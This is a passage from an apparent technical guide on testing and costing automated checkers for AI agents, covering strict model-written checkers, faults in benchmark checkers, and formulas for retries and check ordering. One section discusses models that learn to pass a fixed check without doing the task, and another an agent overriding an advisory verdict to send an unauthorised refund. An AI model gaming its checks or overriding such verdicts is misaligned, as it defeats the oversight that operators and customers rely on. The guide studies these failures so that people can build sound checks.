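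The right cases should differ in whatever the policy leaves open, such as the order of the agent's steps or how often it looks up a record. The wrong cases should include near misses. For a checker that runs at the end of a task, the developer should add a run in which the agent did nothing and one in which it stopped halfway.

Next, the developer breaks the checker on purpose, one condition at a time, and reruns the cases. Programmers call this *mutation testing*. For example, if the developer removes the code that counts earlier refunds, the verdict on the second €80 refund should change from refuse to accept. If no verdict changes, the cases do not test that condition, and the developer needs to add a case that does.

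Passing every test case doesn't prove that a checker's error rate is low. A checker that passes 10% of wrong refunds has a 4% chance of refusing 30 of them in a row, so 30 correct refusals only make rates above about 10% unlikely. This holds only if the cases resemble the agent's real mistakes. Once the checker is in use, the developer can therefore have a judge or a person review a sample of its verdicts. The developer can then settle each disagreement by hand and turn every fault into a new test case. The repairs to OpenComputer's programs began with disagreements of this kind.

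### Checkers that refuse everything

When models write checkers by themselves, they mostly make them too strict. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write a checker for each of 222 agent tasks. For each task, a model received the same instructions and environment as an agent solving it, and had up to 90 minutes. It did not see the solution or the test cases. The 4,993 test cases across all tasks included 222 reference solutions, 1,344 valid variants of those solutions, 2,629 ordinary errors and 798 attempts to trick the checker.

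The checkers accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of right solutions, depending on the model that wrote them, and refused between 79.2% and 96.3% of wrong ones. GPT-6 Astra did best overall, with 67.4% and 94.6%, which gives a balanced accuracy of 81%. The weakest model reached 55%, against 50% for a constant verdict. Results also depended on the kind of task:

| What the checker examined | Tasks | Right solutions accepted, average of 19 models | Wrong solutions refused |
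|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 95 | 79.2% | 85.8% |
| The agent's actions or the resulting state | 80 | 27.7% | 85.2% |
| Changes to code | 47 | 40.2% | 90.6% |

Across nine models, 87.9% to 96.0% of false rejections came from checkers that rejected every solution they saw, right or wrong. This pattern is not visible in an average false rejection rate. If a company had GPT-6 Astra write its checkers, it would lose nearly all the right outputs on about a third of its tasks and very few on the rest, rather than a third of them on every task.

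A high rejection rate for attacks can be equally misleading, because a checker that rejects everything also rejects every attack. On the tasks that involved actions or state, GPT-5.6 Sol's checkers accepted no attacks, but they accepted only 23.0% of correct solutions.

Running each checker on a single correct solution would have exposed most of these faults. GPT-6 Astra wrote four more sets of 222 checkers. In each set, between 87 and 99 checkers rejected at least one correct solution, and at least three quarters of those rejected every correct solution. Running each checker once on a solution known to be correct is therefore the quickest useful test.

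### A permitted query that a checker refused

One of the banking tasks concerns a customer who may close a credit card. The agent has to submit an application for another card and record the reason for the closure. It may also use a query that reads the customer's history of disputed payments without changing the bank's records.

GPT-6 Astra wrote a checker to catch changes that the task did not call for. The checker rejected any run that used a tool outside a list of permitted tools, but Astra had left the dispute query off the list. All nine correct solutions in the test set used that query, so the checker rejected them all as containing an "unrelated or unsupported mutation" before checking the application or the closure reason.

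The model had tested the checker on a solution it expected to pass. That solution did not use the query, so it could not have exposed the omission. The test also failed because the model had used up its 20 allowed runs in the banking environment, so the checker could not replay the solution and returned a refusal. The model delivered the checker anyway and acknowledged that it had never confirmed that the checker would accept a solution.

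Testing the checker on a correct solution with one harmless lookup added would have exposed the fault. A better rule would check what changed in the database instead of which tools the agent used, since a read-only query cannot make an unwanted change.

Yin and colleagues traced false rejections by 16 checkers to conditions that the task did not impose. Eight of these checkers had passed the model's tests because the model had tried only solutions that met the extra condition. One rejected any patch that edited a file named `__init__.py`. The correct fix edited such a file, but the model's test patch did not. The other eight, including the banking checker, had never accepted a correct solution. One of them counted office items with a keyword list that left out headphones. The researchers chose these 16 to explain failures, so the even split can't be used to estimate how common each cause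 is.

More reasoning did not help. At a higher effort setting, GPT-6 Astra's balanced accuracy changed by less than one point, and it ran out of test runs far more often (in one harness, on 77 of 127 tasks instead of 4). A developer who has a model write a checker should reserve some test runs for the finished checker and supply correct solutions that the model did not write, such as past outputs that a person has approved.

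### One right solution is not enough

A test suite for code can accept the developers' own fix and still be poor at telling other correct patches from wrong ones. In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write tests for 619 software problems. They ran those tests on 82,579 patches, with about 45 correct and 89 wrong patches per problem. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 88.6% of the wrong patches but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8's tests were more balanced, rejecting 74.1% of the wrong patches and accepting 76.5% of the correct ones.

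GPT-5.6 Sol's tests failed on the old code and passed on the developers' fix for 59.3% of the problems. For only 9.2% of the problems, they also classified every other patch correctly, which was still the best result of the 12 agents. That standard is strict, since a single error in more than a hundred verdicts counts as failure, and the researchers had removed the easier problems. Patches were also counted as right or wrong based on the official tests, and such tests have faults too.

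In one problem, the web server Caddy failed to start when a setting listed several network addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests for it failed on the old code and passed on the fix, as they should. However, they required an error message when the setting was empty, which the request did not mention, and they did not check the order of the addresses, which the official tests do. They accepted 49.1% of correct patches and rejected 66.2% of wrong ones, so passing them would multiply the odds that a patch is correct by only about 1.5.

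### Learning a checker from labelled outputs

If a company already has outputs that people have marked right or wrong, a model can use them to improve a checker. In *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026), a model first writes several small sets of Python functions, with each function testing one property. A program runs every set on the labelled outputs. One model call then diagnoses the faults from up to ten false acceptances and ten false rejections, and another call edits the functions. After 20 rounds, the program keeps the set that agrees best with the labels. The final sets contained one to six functions.

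The labelled outputs came from GPT-4.1. The researchers then ran the functions unchanged on answers by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to see whether they would work for a different agent. The table shows some of the results as F1 scores, where 100 means perfect agreement with the labels.

| Task | Model that wrote the functions | First draft | After the search | On the other model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
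| Competition mathematics | GPT-5.4 | 38.8 | 80.1 | 74.8 |
| Competition mathematics | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.8 | 73.1 | 53.3 |
| Programming | GPT-5.4 | 47.4 | 79.6 | 78.7 |
| Function calls | GPT-5.4 | 30.1 | 85.1 | 49.7 |
| Following instructions | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.4 | 81.5 | 79.5 |

The first drafts have the same fault as the checkers in *VerifierBench*. The published scores are consistent with an F1 computed separately for right and wrong outputs and then averaged. If so, 8 of the 20 first drafts, including both for competition mathematics in the table, scored the same as a program that rejects every output. The search repaired most of them, but the scores after the search are optimistic because they were measured on the same outputs used to find the faults.

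Only some sets worked about as well on the second model's answers. The largest drop in the table, from 85.1 to 49.7 on function calls, may reflect a shortage of right answers more than a fault in the functions, because a program that rejected all 240 answers would also score 49.7 if only three of them were right. Claude Haiku 4.5's drop from 73.1 to 53.3 is better evidence that a checker can depend on patterns specific to the model it was tuned on. A company that changes its agent's model should rerun the test cases, label a fresh sample of outputs and compare *f* and *t* separately, since a combined score may not show which one changed.

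The functions also depend on a model call that reads the output and fills in the fields they test. In the best set for competition mathematics, one of these fields is "reference_answer", which a model would have to supply for any problem without a known answer.

### Faults in published checkers

People who publish a benchmark have a strong reason to get its checkers right, but they still make mistakes. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) audited the official checkers of six agent benchmarks by running them on solutions they had independently determined to be right or wrong. They made wrong solutions by removing a step from a right one or slightly changing a value, and made more right ones by adding something harmless, such as an extra lookup.

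| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Faults that the researchers confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 tasks accept a wrong solution or refuse a right one |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 146 | 33 tasks accept a near miss, and in 24 others doing nothing passes the database check |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 tasks give full marks to the reference patch with one block of changes missing |
| MCP-Atlas (one model judge for all tasks) | 500 | In 72 tasks the verdict changes on identical input, and in 47 the judge refuses a correct paraphrase |
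| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | 6 tasks accept a defective output |
| TB-Science | 39 | 3 tasks accept a defective output |

The programs' mistakes were mostly accepting work they should have rejected. One program in Agents' Last Exam compared five totals after a data transfer but never checked which customer each transaction belonged to, so it gave full marks when every transaction went to "unknown customer". In the 24 τ²-bench tasks, the reference solution leaves the database unchanged. In 23 of them, the checker tests only the state of the database, so an agent that never replies to the customer would pass.

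The model judge in MCP-Atlas was instructed to allow numerical errors of up to 5%, but it rejected values that were 4% off in 100 tasks and accepted values that were 6% off in 40. Code should be used to compare two numbers. Verdicts also changed on identical input at temperature zero, the setting meant to minimise random variation, so an operator who uses a judge should run some cases more than once, even at that setting.

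A model helped find the faults in Agents' Last Exam, but most of the possible faults it reported were not confirmed. It read the checkers' code and reported 723, of which 158 remained after a second model tried to refute them. The researchers turned 70 of these into runnable solutions. Running them confirmed 36 faults and refuted two, and nearly all the rest were inconclusive because the reference solution itself did not get full marks. A model can easily propose test cases, but only running them shows whether the checker is at fault.

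Zhang and colleagues also built a system that writes checkers. It gives the model an exact description of the evidence the checker will receive, a library of rules that tasks leave unstated, and nine principles for writing the code. For example, a check should test the outcome and be as loose as possible while still separating right solutions from wrong ones. On τ²-bench, agreement with the official verdicts (kappa, with a missing verdict counted as an error) was 0.79 with all three parts. Without the principles it was 0.25, because the model wrote more conditions and rejected more right solutions. The best general-purpose coding agent reached 0.73, but its gap from the full system is small, since two runs of the same agent differed by 0.08. The system was still too strict on Terminal-Bench, where its checkers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

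One of the new system's checkers shows how to test a function when the correct answers are unknown. The task was to write a function that locates damage on a metal plate from ultrasound signals. The agent's files included a placeholder function that always returned the centre of the plate. A checker written by a general-purpose agent accepted the placeholder because it tested only whether the answer was a point on the plate. The new system's checker altered the signals to simulate damage at three chosen points, then required the function to locate each point to within 3 cm. The placeholder failed on the first point.

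### Answer checkers and their settings

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four set-ups for checking mathematics answers without human labelling. A program rewrote 4,990 known answers in ways that could not change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, so every rejection was an error. Xin tested each set-up only on the kinds of rewriting it was meant to handle. The set-ups accepted between 54% and 95% of the equivalent answers, and their errors were mostly over small differences in format.

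| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Share of inputs that got any verdict |
|---|---|---|
| String rules from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 100% |
| Exact, then numerical, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, reading mathematical markup | 79.9% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% |

The last two rows show the same software with different settings, which gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the answers. Spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the errors in the third row. Once a developer knows about these errors, a few lines of code can fix most of them. The second checker never refused an equivalent answer that it could parse. All its failures were crashes, so it needs a better parser, while the others need looser rules. A log that recorded both crashes and wrong refusals as "refused" would hide this difference.

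The second checker also accepted wrong answers. It allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it rejected answers that were off by one when the correct value was below 10,000 but accepted them when it was 10,000 or more. In a shop that stores amounts in cents, it would accept a refund that was one cent too high if the correct amount was at least €100. Tests with smaller amounts would not expose this, so test values should cover the whole range the checker will be used on.

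These variants are not equally common in real outputs, so the percentages are not the error rates a user would see. Other evidence suggests that the problem is still large in practice. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 answers that a checker had rejected, 38.5% of which were right. They also report that changing only how a program extracts the answer from the text can move a model's score on a mathematics benchmark by up to 10 points. In another study they cite, 16.4% of the answers researchers had selected as wrong were right, because the reference answer was incomplete or the comparison had failed.

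A developer who adopts an existing checker should test it on outputs from the agent it will check. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the team ran several mathematics checkers on its own model's solutions and compared their verdicts with human judgement. Two of the checkers more often accepted wrong answers and rejected correct ones. The team chose Math-Verify, which can still fail on problems with several answers. The developer should also record the checker's version and settings, because changing either can change the verdicts.

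### When outputs adapt to the check

A system that trains against a fixed check, or keeps revising its work until the check passes, can end up passing the check without doing the task. The warning sign is that the checker accepts more outputs while independent audits find no improvement in quality. Suppose a checker accepts 700 of 1,000 outputs in January, and an audit finds that 95% of those are correct. In June it accepts 800 of 1,000, but only 75% of those are correct. The acceptance counts alone would suggest an improvement, but the number of correct outputs delivered has fallen from 665 to 600.

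You can't tell from a checker's own log whether some of the answers it accepted are wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this for a model that trains on a fixed checker's verdicts, assuming that the checker never rejects a right answer. The record of prompts, answers and verdicts has the same distribution whether all the accepted answers are right or some are wrong, so collecting more of it doesn't help. In the paper's experiment with a language model, the share of answers accepted rose while the share that were correct fell. Feedback from audits of some of the accepted answers reversed the decline in correctness.

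Some gaps in a checker do less harm. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which training against incomplete tests inflated the training score by 8.4 points without changing accuracy on independent tests. They conclude that the damage depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce those errors.

An operator can look for faults in the checker by regularly auditing a random sample of the outputs it accepted. The auditor should be a person, or a check that uses evidence the regular checker does not read. After fixing a fault that the audit exposed, the operator can run the new version of the checker on everything the old one accepted.

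## Calculating whether a further check pays and where it goes

A developer who knows a checker's error rates still has to decide whether to use it. Each check takes money and time, and it rejects some correct outputs along with wrong ones. The decision depends on how often the agent is right, how serious a mistake would be, and which mistakes the other checks already catch.

### What repeated attempts can reach

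Let *p* be the share of the agent's outputs that are right before any check (*r* in the earlier formula). The share that is both right and accepted is *a* = *pt*. The checker accepts a share *s* = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f* of all outputs, so the precision of acceptance is *a*/*s*.

Many pipelines respond to a refusal by having the agent try again, and deliver the first output that passes. For attempt *k* to end the run with a right output, the checker must refuse the first *k* − 1 attempts and then accept a right one, which has probability (1 − *s*)ᵏ⁻¹*a*. Adding this up over *N* attempts gives

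success within *N* attempts = (*a*/*s*)(1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ).

The second factor is the chance that the checker accepts at least one attempt, and it approaches 1 as *N* grows. The first factor stays the same, because a 50th attempt that passes is no more likely to be right than a first attempt that passes. The chance of success therefore can never exceed *a*/*s*. Raising this limit requires a better agent or a checker with a higher *t*/*f*.

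The ceiling argument comes from *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024). *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the formula for *N* attempts and proves that choosing at random among all accepted outputs has the same success rate as delivering the first accepted one.

### Tests, a judge, or both

Suppose an agent gets 30% of its outputs right. A test suite passes 95% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones. A judge passes 84% of correct outputs and 34% of wrong ones, roughly the rates of the language model in the MATH-500 comparison. The table shows how often the pipeline delivers a correct output.

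| Check | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 28.5% | 71.3% | 79.3% | 80.3% |
| Judge | 25.2% | 49.7% | 51.4% | 51.4% |
| Both, with independent errors | 23.9% | 71.2% | 86.7% | 91.0% |
| Both, if the judge passes every wrong output that the tests pass | 23.9% | 65.2% | 75.5% | 77.4% |

When the errors are independent, the pass rates multiply, so right outputs pass both checks 80% of the time (0.95 × 0.84) and wrong ones 3.4% of the time (0.10 × 0.34). In the last row, 10% of wrong outputs still pass both checks and the judge removes only right ones, so the pipeline would do better without it. The judge has the same error rates in both rows, so measuring each checker separately can't show which row applies. Since judges often share errors with one another, a developer shouldn't assume that a judge and a test suite fail independently.

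With five attempts, adding an independent judge barely changes the share of tasks on which the pipeline delivers a correct output. Wrong deliveries fall from 17.5% to 7.1% of tasks, while tasks with no delivery rise from 11.2% to 21.7%. This is a good trade if a wrong output does more harm than no output.

With a single attempt, every check in the table lowers success below the agent's own 30%, because nothing replaces a rejected output. Iyengar measured the same effect on SWE-bench Verified, where filtering a single patch through a model judge reduced the share of tasks solved from 32.5% to 25.1%. His method for choosing a policy from labelled attempts selected no judge for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. With two or more attempts, delivering the patch that the judge scored highest did better than any threshold he tried.

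### When some tasks are much harder than others

The formula assumes that attempts at a task are independent and that *p*, *t* and *f* stay the same from one attempt to the next. It therefore applies to one task at a time, and using an average *p* for a mixed set of tasks can badly mislead. In the data Iyengar analysed, Llama-3-8B solved competition problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include at least one right answer 96% of the time. The real figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

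To see how this affects the ceiling, suppose an extreme case in which the agent still gets 30% of outputs right on average, but is right 90% of the time on a third of the tasks and never on the rest. With one attempt, the tests let through right outputs on 28.5% of tasks and wrong ones on 7%, as before. With ten attempts, they let through right outputs on 32.9% of tasks and wrong ones on 43.8%. The extra attempts go almost entirely to tasks the agent can't do, where any output that passes is wrong.

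Stroebl and colleagues found a milder form of this in code. They generated at least 200 solutions per task and model for HumanEval, used the original tests as the checker, and used a much larger set of tests to judge whether solutions were actually correct. As they allowed more attempts, the share of wrong solutions rose, because the easy tasks were soon finished and the hard ones remained. They then gave each correct solution delivered a value of 1 and each wrong one a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8, and treated computing as free. At a penalty of 4, none of the four models they plotted benefited from more than five attempts, and at high enough penalties the best number of attempts was sometimes zero.

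If a wrong output does *c* times as much harm as a right one does good, delivering an output is worthwhile only when its chance of being right exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*). When *c* is 4, that threshold is 80%. Outputs that pass the tests in the example barely reach 80% on average, so they would fall short on the harder tasks.

A developer shouldn't adopt "five" as a rule, because the best number of attempts varied widely between models, especially at low costs, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier. A more durable result is that no number of attempts lets a weak model catch up with a strong one if the strong model is right more often on its first attempt than the weak model is on outputs that pass the checker.

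Stroebl and colleagues found that a larger share of passing solutions were wrong for weak models than for strong ones. Iyengar found that *f* was higher for strong models, rising from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o on HumanEval. These results are compatible because the first is a share of all passing solutions, while *f* is a share of all wrong solutions. Suppose a weak model gets 10% of solutions right, a strong one gets 90% right, and the tests pass every right solution. With Iyengar's values of *f*, 88% of the weak model's passing solutions are right, compared with 97% of the strong model's, because the strong model produces far fewer wrong solutions to begin with.

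The ceiling also appears in mathematics when a checker compares only final answers. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read solutions with correct final answers and found that some used flawed reasoning. Sampling more solutions or searching step by step did not solve the problem. The flawed reasoning matters only if the user needs a valid argument and not just the number.

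### When more judge calls lower precision

Asking a judge several times and taking the majority seems as if it should help. Let *T*ₖ be the share of right outputs that a majority of *k* calls accepts, and *F*ₖ the share of wrong ones. Iyengar shows that *k* calls give a lower ceiling than one call exactly when

*F*ₖ/*F*₁ > *T*ₖ/*T*₁,

which means that voting increases false acceptances by a larger factor than right ones. A majority vote strengthens whatever most calls already favour. If a wrong answer fools 70% of calls, it will fool a majority of nine more than 70% of the time.

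Whether this happens depends on the task. Iyengar compared one judge call with nine on answers by Llama-3.1-70B, picking the judge for each call at random from the same eight models. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Change from one call to nine | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 5% more | 25% fewer |
| Right answers accepted | 3% more | 7% more |
| Average ceiling | Stays at about 72% | Rises from 57% to 64% |
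| Success with 64 attempts | Almost unchanged | 4.8 points higher |

On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Nine calls lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems. The average barely changed, so the extra calls there were mostly a waste of money.

Money spent on judge calls could instead buy more attempts. When a judge call cost as much as an attempt and the total budget was fixed, always using nine judge calls did worse than the best plan by 1.7 points on MATH-500 and 3.8 on GPQA. Always using one did worse by only 0.1 points on MATH-500 but 2.6 on GPQA. Iyengar therefore recommends choosing a plan based on a small labelled pilot. Across his tests, plans chosen this way came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one test. Success rates forecast from the pilots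 were often several points off, but a developer only needs to know which plan is better. The pilot must use the same agent and kind of tasks as the pipeline.

### The payoff rule

Success rates treat a wrong delivery as no worse than an empty one, which is rarely true outside a benchmark. To account for the difference, let *L* be the loss from delivering a wrong output, *R* the loss from refusing a right one and *c* the cost of running the check. A check pays when

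(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*L* > *c* + *p*(1 − *t*)*R*.

The left side is the loss the check prevents per output, and the right side is the cost of the check. Refusing a wrong output also has a cost, such as a new attempt or a person's time, so *L* should be the loss after subtracting that cost.

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) reports results for a checker at the end of 229 retail runs. The checker refused 83 of the 137 wrong results and 16 of the 92 right ones. If the running cost is negligible, the check is worthwhile when 83*L* exceeds 16*R*, so accepting a wrong result needs to be only about a fifth as harmful as refusing a right one.

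Those agents were wrong on 60% of runs. If an agent is right 95% of the time and the checker's error rates stay the same, *L* has to be at least 5.5 times *R* for the check to be worthwhile, because there are few wrong results to catch and many right ones that the checker might refuse. A clearly worthwhile check can therefore stop being worthwhile when a company upgrades its agent, even before accounting for the stronger agent's mistakes being harder to detect.

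For a second or third check, the developer has to measure *p*, *t* and *f* on the outputs that the earlier checks let through. In the example with tests and a judge, 80% of the outputs that pass the tests are right. If the judge refuses 66% of the wrong ones among them, it prevents a loss of 0.13*L* per output it checks. If it passes all of the wrong ones, it prevents no loss and isn't worth running at any price. A trial on all of the agent's outputs would show the judge refusing 66% of wrong ones in both cases.

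### What a check costs in money and time

Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Flagship models* list the two companies' model prices in November 2026. At those prices, a judge that reads 5,000 tokens of policy and conversation and writes a 500-token verdict costs from under 0.1 cents to 6 cents, depending on the model.

| Model | Input and output price per million tokens | One judge call |
|---|---|---|
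| Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 and $40 | 6 cents |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 and $20 | 3 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 and $10 | 1.5 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 and $0.50 | 0.075 cents |

The length of the verdict affects the cost more than the table shows. If Fable 5.2 writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before its verdict, the call costs 26 cents. Storing the fixed part of the prompt saves money, since Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens to reread stored text with that model. If the policy takes up 4,000 of the 5,000 input tokens, the six-cent call falls to about three cents once the policy is stored.

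A lookup in the company's own database costs almost nothing per run, but running code in a hosted environment may cost more than calling a small model. After a monthly free allowance, Anthropic charges $0.05 an hour with a five-minute minimum, so a short test run costs 0.42 cents. OpenAI's smallest environment costs 0.75 cents for five minutes. Either costs several times as much as a Haiku 5.5 call.

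*HALLMARK* (2026) found that model checks of citations cost about a hundred times as much as rule-based tools, which run locally for a fraction of a cent per reference. Running the model as an agent multiplied its cost by another two to five without a proportional gain in accuracy. The study concludes that model checks are worth the cost mainly where faulty references are common or a person reviews the flags afterwards. The payoff rule predicts the same for a checker with many false rejections.

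Both companies also charge more for faster responses. Anthropic's fast mode for Fable 5.2 is up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price. OpenAI charges three times the normal rate for its "Ultrafast" service until the end of February 2027. It also takes 40% off eligible GPT-6.2 Astra requests that can wait up to eight hours. The same judge call therefore costs 3.6 cents for an overnight audit and 18 cents when a customer needs the fastest possible answer.

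Delay can matter more than price. *Sherlock* (2025) found that single model-based verifiers increased the time to produce an output by up to 28.9 times and its cost by up to 53.2 times, though these worst cases came from methods with several rounds of feedback. Running two checks at once means waiting only as long as the slower one takes, but the company pays for both even if the first would have rejected the output.

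Retrying after a check rejects an output often costs more than the check. Suppose an attempt by the agent costs 50 cents, a test run 0.42 cents and a judge call six cents. With the tests alone, each accepted output costs $1.42, because the agent needs 2.8 attempts on average. Adding an independent judge raises this to $2.00. Judge calls account for eight cents of the increase and extra attempts for the other 50. The share of accepted outputs that are correct rises from 80% to 91%, so adding the judge saves money if a wrong output costs more than about $5.40.

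*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this cost with any number of repeated checks. On a set of arithmetic tasks, a yes-or-no check by GPT-6 Astra cost 0.874 times as much as producing the answer. Applied to the judge in the example, the formula gives a cost per accepted output of 3.8 times the cost of one attempt if each output is checked once, and 9.4 times if it is checked twice. The second check would raise precision from 51% to 72%, but only if its errors were independent of the first's, which is unlikely when both checks are calls to the same model.

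### When a program recovers its build cost

A program usually costs more to write and test than a judge's prompt. If *B* is the extra cost and the program saves *d* on each run, it breaks even after *B*/*d* runs. Suppose *B* is $1,000, the program costs nothing to run, and the only saving is the price of the model calls it replaces. It then breaks even after about 17,000 runs if it replaces Fable 5.2, 67,000 if it replaces Sonnet 5.5 and 1.3 million if it replaces Haiku 5.5.

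These counts change whenever model prices change. The price fell from $10 and $50 per million tokens with the release of Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and that alone raised the first count from about 13,000. As prices fall, a developer who compares only running costs will find fewer programs worth writing.

Errors usually matter far more. The full cost of a checker per run is its running cost plus the loss from both kinds of mistake, *c* + (1 − *p*)*fL* + *p*(1 − *t*)*R*. Suppose a refund agent is right 95% of the time, a wrong refund costs $50 and sending a right one to an employee costs $4. (All the rates here are invented.)

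| Checker | Wrong refunds passed | Right refunds refused | Loss from mistakes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 20% | 5% | 69 cents |
| Program | 2% | 2% | 13 cents |

The program now recovers its $1,000 cost after about 1,600 runs when compared with Fable 5.2 and 1,800 when compared with Haiku 5.5, so the model's price hardly affects the result. If the policy changes every month and each update costs $200, the program also needs about 350 runs a month to cover its maintenance.

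The same formula can show that a program isn't worth running. On average, the checkers that GPT-6 Astra wrote for *VerifierBench* rejected about a third of correct outputs. At that rate, false rejections alone would cost a program that checks refunds $1.25 per run, so it wouldn't pay for itself even if it were free to run.

### Which check goes first

If an output must pass every check, the pipeline can stop at the first refusal, and the order of the checks affects the cost but not the verdict. Suppose check A costs *c*₁ and refuses a share *q*₁ of outputs, and check B costs *c*₂ and refuses *q*₂. Running A first costs *c*₁ + (1 − *q*₁)*c*₂ on average, and running B first costs *c*₂ + (1 − *q*₂)*c*₁. A should go first when

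*c*₁/*q*₁ < *c*₂/*q*₂.

The check with the lowest ratio of cost to chance of refusal therefore goes first. With more than two checks, the same comparison applies to any two neighbours in the sequence. *Adjustable Coins* (2020) proves the rule for any number of independent tests by swapping neighbours in this way.

In the running example, the tests cost 0.42 cents and reject 64.5% of outputs, so their ratio of cost to rejection rate is 0.65 cents. A Fable 5.2 judge costs six cents and rejects 51%, for a ratio of 11.8 cents. The tests have the lower ratio, so they should go first. This order costs 2.6 cents per output, against 6.2 cents for the reverse. A Haiku 5.5 judge with the same error rates as the Fable judge has a ratio of 0.15 cents and should go before the tests. Running programs first is a good habit because they are usually cheaper, but it isn't always the cheapest order.

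Ünlüyurt (2025), in *Sequential testing problem*, reviews the research on this kind of problem, including several conditions under which the simple rule fails:

- **Related verdicts.** Suppose two test suites cost one cent each and refuse the same 60% of outputs, while a judge costs two cents and refuses half of whatever it sees. The rule puts both suites first, at an average cost of 2.2 cents. Putting the judge between them costs 2.0 cents, since the second suite catches nothing that the first missed.
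- **Fixed sequences.** A query for a refund in the payments table has to wait until the agent has sent the refund.
- **Shared costs.** Several test suites in one hosted environment pay the five-minute minimum only once, so it makes sense to run them together.
- **Imperfect checks.** The rule finds the cheapest way to reach the pipeline's verdict. If the verdict can be wrong, the cheapest order says nothing about whether each check is worth including.

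With two checks, the rule holds even if their verdicts are related, because the comparison uses only each check's own refusal rate. There is no known fast way to find the best order for many related checks. But five checks have only 120 possible orders, so a developer can run every check on a few hundred outputs and use the results to calculate the cost of each order.

If one acceptance is enough, as when a judge reviews only the answers that a rule checker rejected, the check with the lowest ratio of cost to chance of *acceptance* goes first instead.

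### Spacing checks over a long task

An agent that works through many steps can carry an early mistake into everything that follows. Checking each step is expensive, but waiting until the end means that a single mistake wastes the whole run. Zhao and colleagues calculate the best interval for a task of *n* steps, where each step goes wrong with probability *ε*, a perfect check costs *c* times as much as a step, and a failed check sends the agent back to the last point that passed. Checking every *k* steps costs

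(*n*/*k*)(*k* + *c*)(1 − *ε*)⁻ᵏ

on average, and when errors are rare and checks cheap, the best interval is close to √(*c*/*ε*).

The formula was tested on 16-step calculations, where GPT-6 Astra made a mistake on 4.9% of steps. If a check counts as one step, the formula gives a total of 33.6 steps for checking every step, 24.4 for checking every four and 38.0 for checking only at the end. The measured total for checking every four steps was 24.2. In a separate trial, where a check counted as slightly less than a step, checking every four steps produced 99 correct results out of 100, compared with 51 out of 100 without checks. The checker was a program that computed the right result for each segment, so a judge that makes mistakes would do worse.

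In real tasks, a check is more useful at some steps than at others. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) had a verifier compare possible next actions for a coding agent. When the verifier checked only while the agent was finishing its work, it covered 4% of steps and the agent solved 76.6% of tasks, at 1.29 times the cost of running the agent without a verifier. Checking every five steps covered 21% of steps and needed about five times as many verifier calls, but the agent solved slightly fewer tasks (75.0%).

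A check also has to come after the mistake it is meant to catch. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) models a check on the data that a step receives. Such a check can't detect errors the step itself makes. Suppose 2% of inputs are faulty, the step fails on 20% of good ones, and each failure costs €50. Even a perfect input check saves only €0.80 per run, while the step's own failures cost €10. The developer should improve the step or check its output.

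The formula for spacing checks assumes that a failed check only means repeating work, so it doesn't cover an action the agent can't undo, such as a refund. An irreversible action needs its own check beforehand, even if the best interval for the rest of the task is four steps.

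## Enforcing verdicts and keeping an audit record

A check before an irreversible action is useful only if a refusal stops the action. Suppose a judge finds that a refund request came too late, and the harness adds that finding to the agent's prompt as advice. The agent may still decide that the customer deserves an exception and send the money. If the verdict is binding, the harness blocks the payment call, whatever the agent writes next.

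Warning an agent about a suspect number can have little effect. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* reports that withholding the number prevented far more wrong answers than warning about it.

False rejections also do more harm when verdicts are binding, because the agent can't get past them. A checker that refuses every output, as many did in *VerifierBench*, then stops all work. A company can therefore try out a new checker before enforcing its verdicts. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) describes a service with an "observe" setting, which records any call the rules would have refused and then lets it run. After a few weeks, the company can review these records and decide whether to enforce the rules.

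The company also has to decide what happens when the checker gives no answer, for example because its database is down. The harness can refuse the call, or it can run the call and record that it wasn't checked. The service in Shaw's study runs the call by default, so a company that wants fully binding refusals has to change that setting.

### Four conditions for a binding check

*VReAct* sets four conditions that a check must meet to count as verification:

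- **A separate checker.** The verdict comes from something other than the component that produced the output. This can be program code, a different model or, at a minimum, a fresh call that sees only part of the material.
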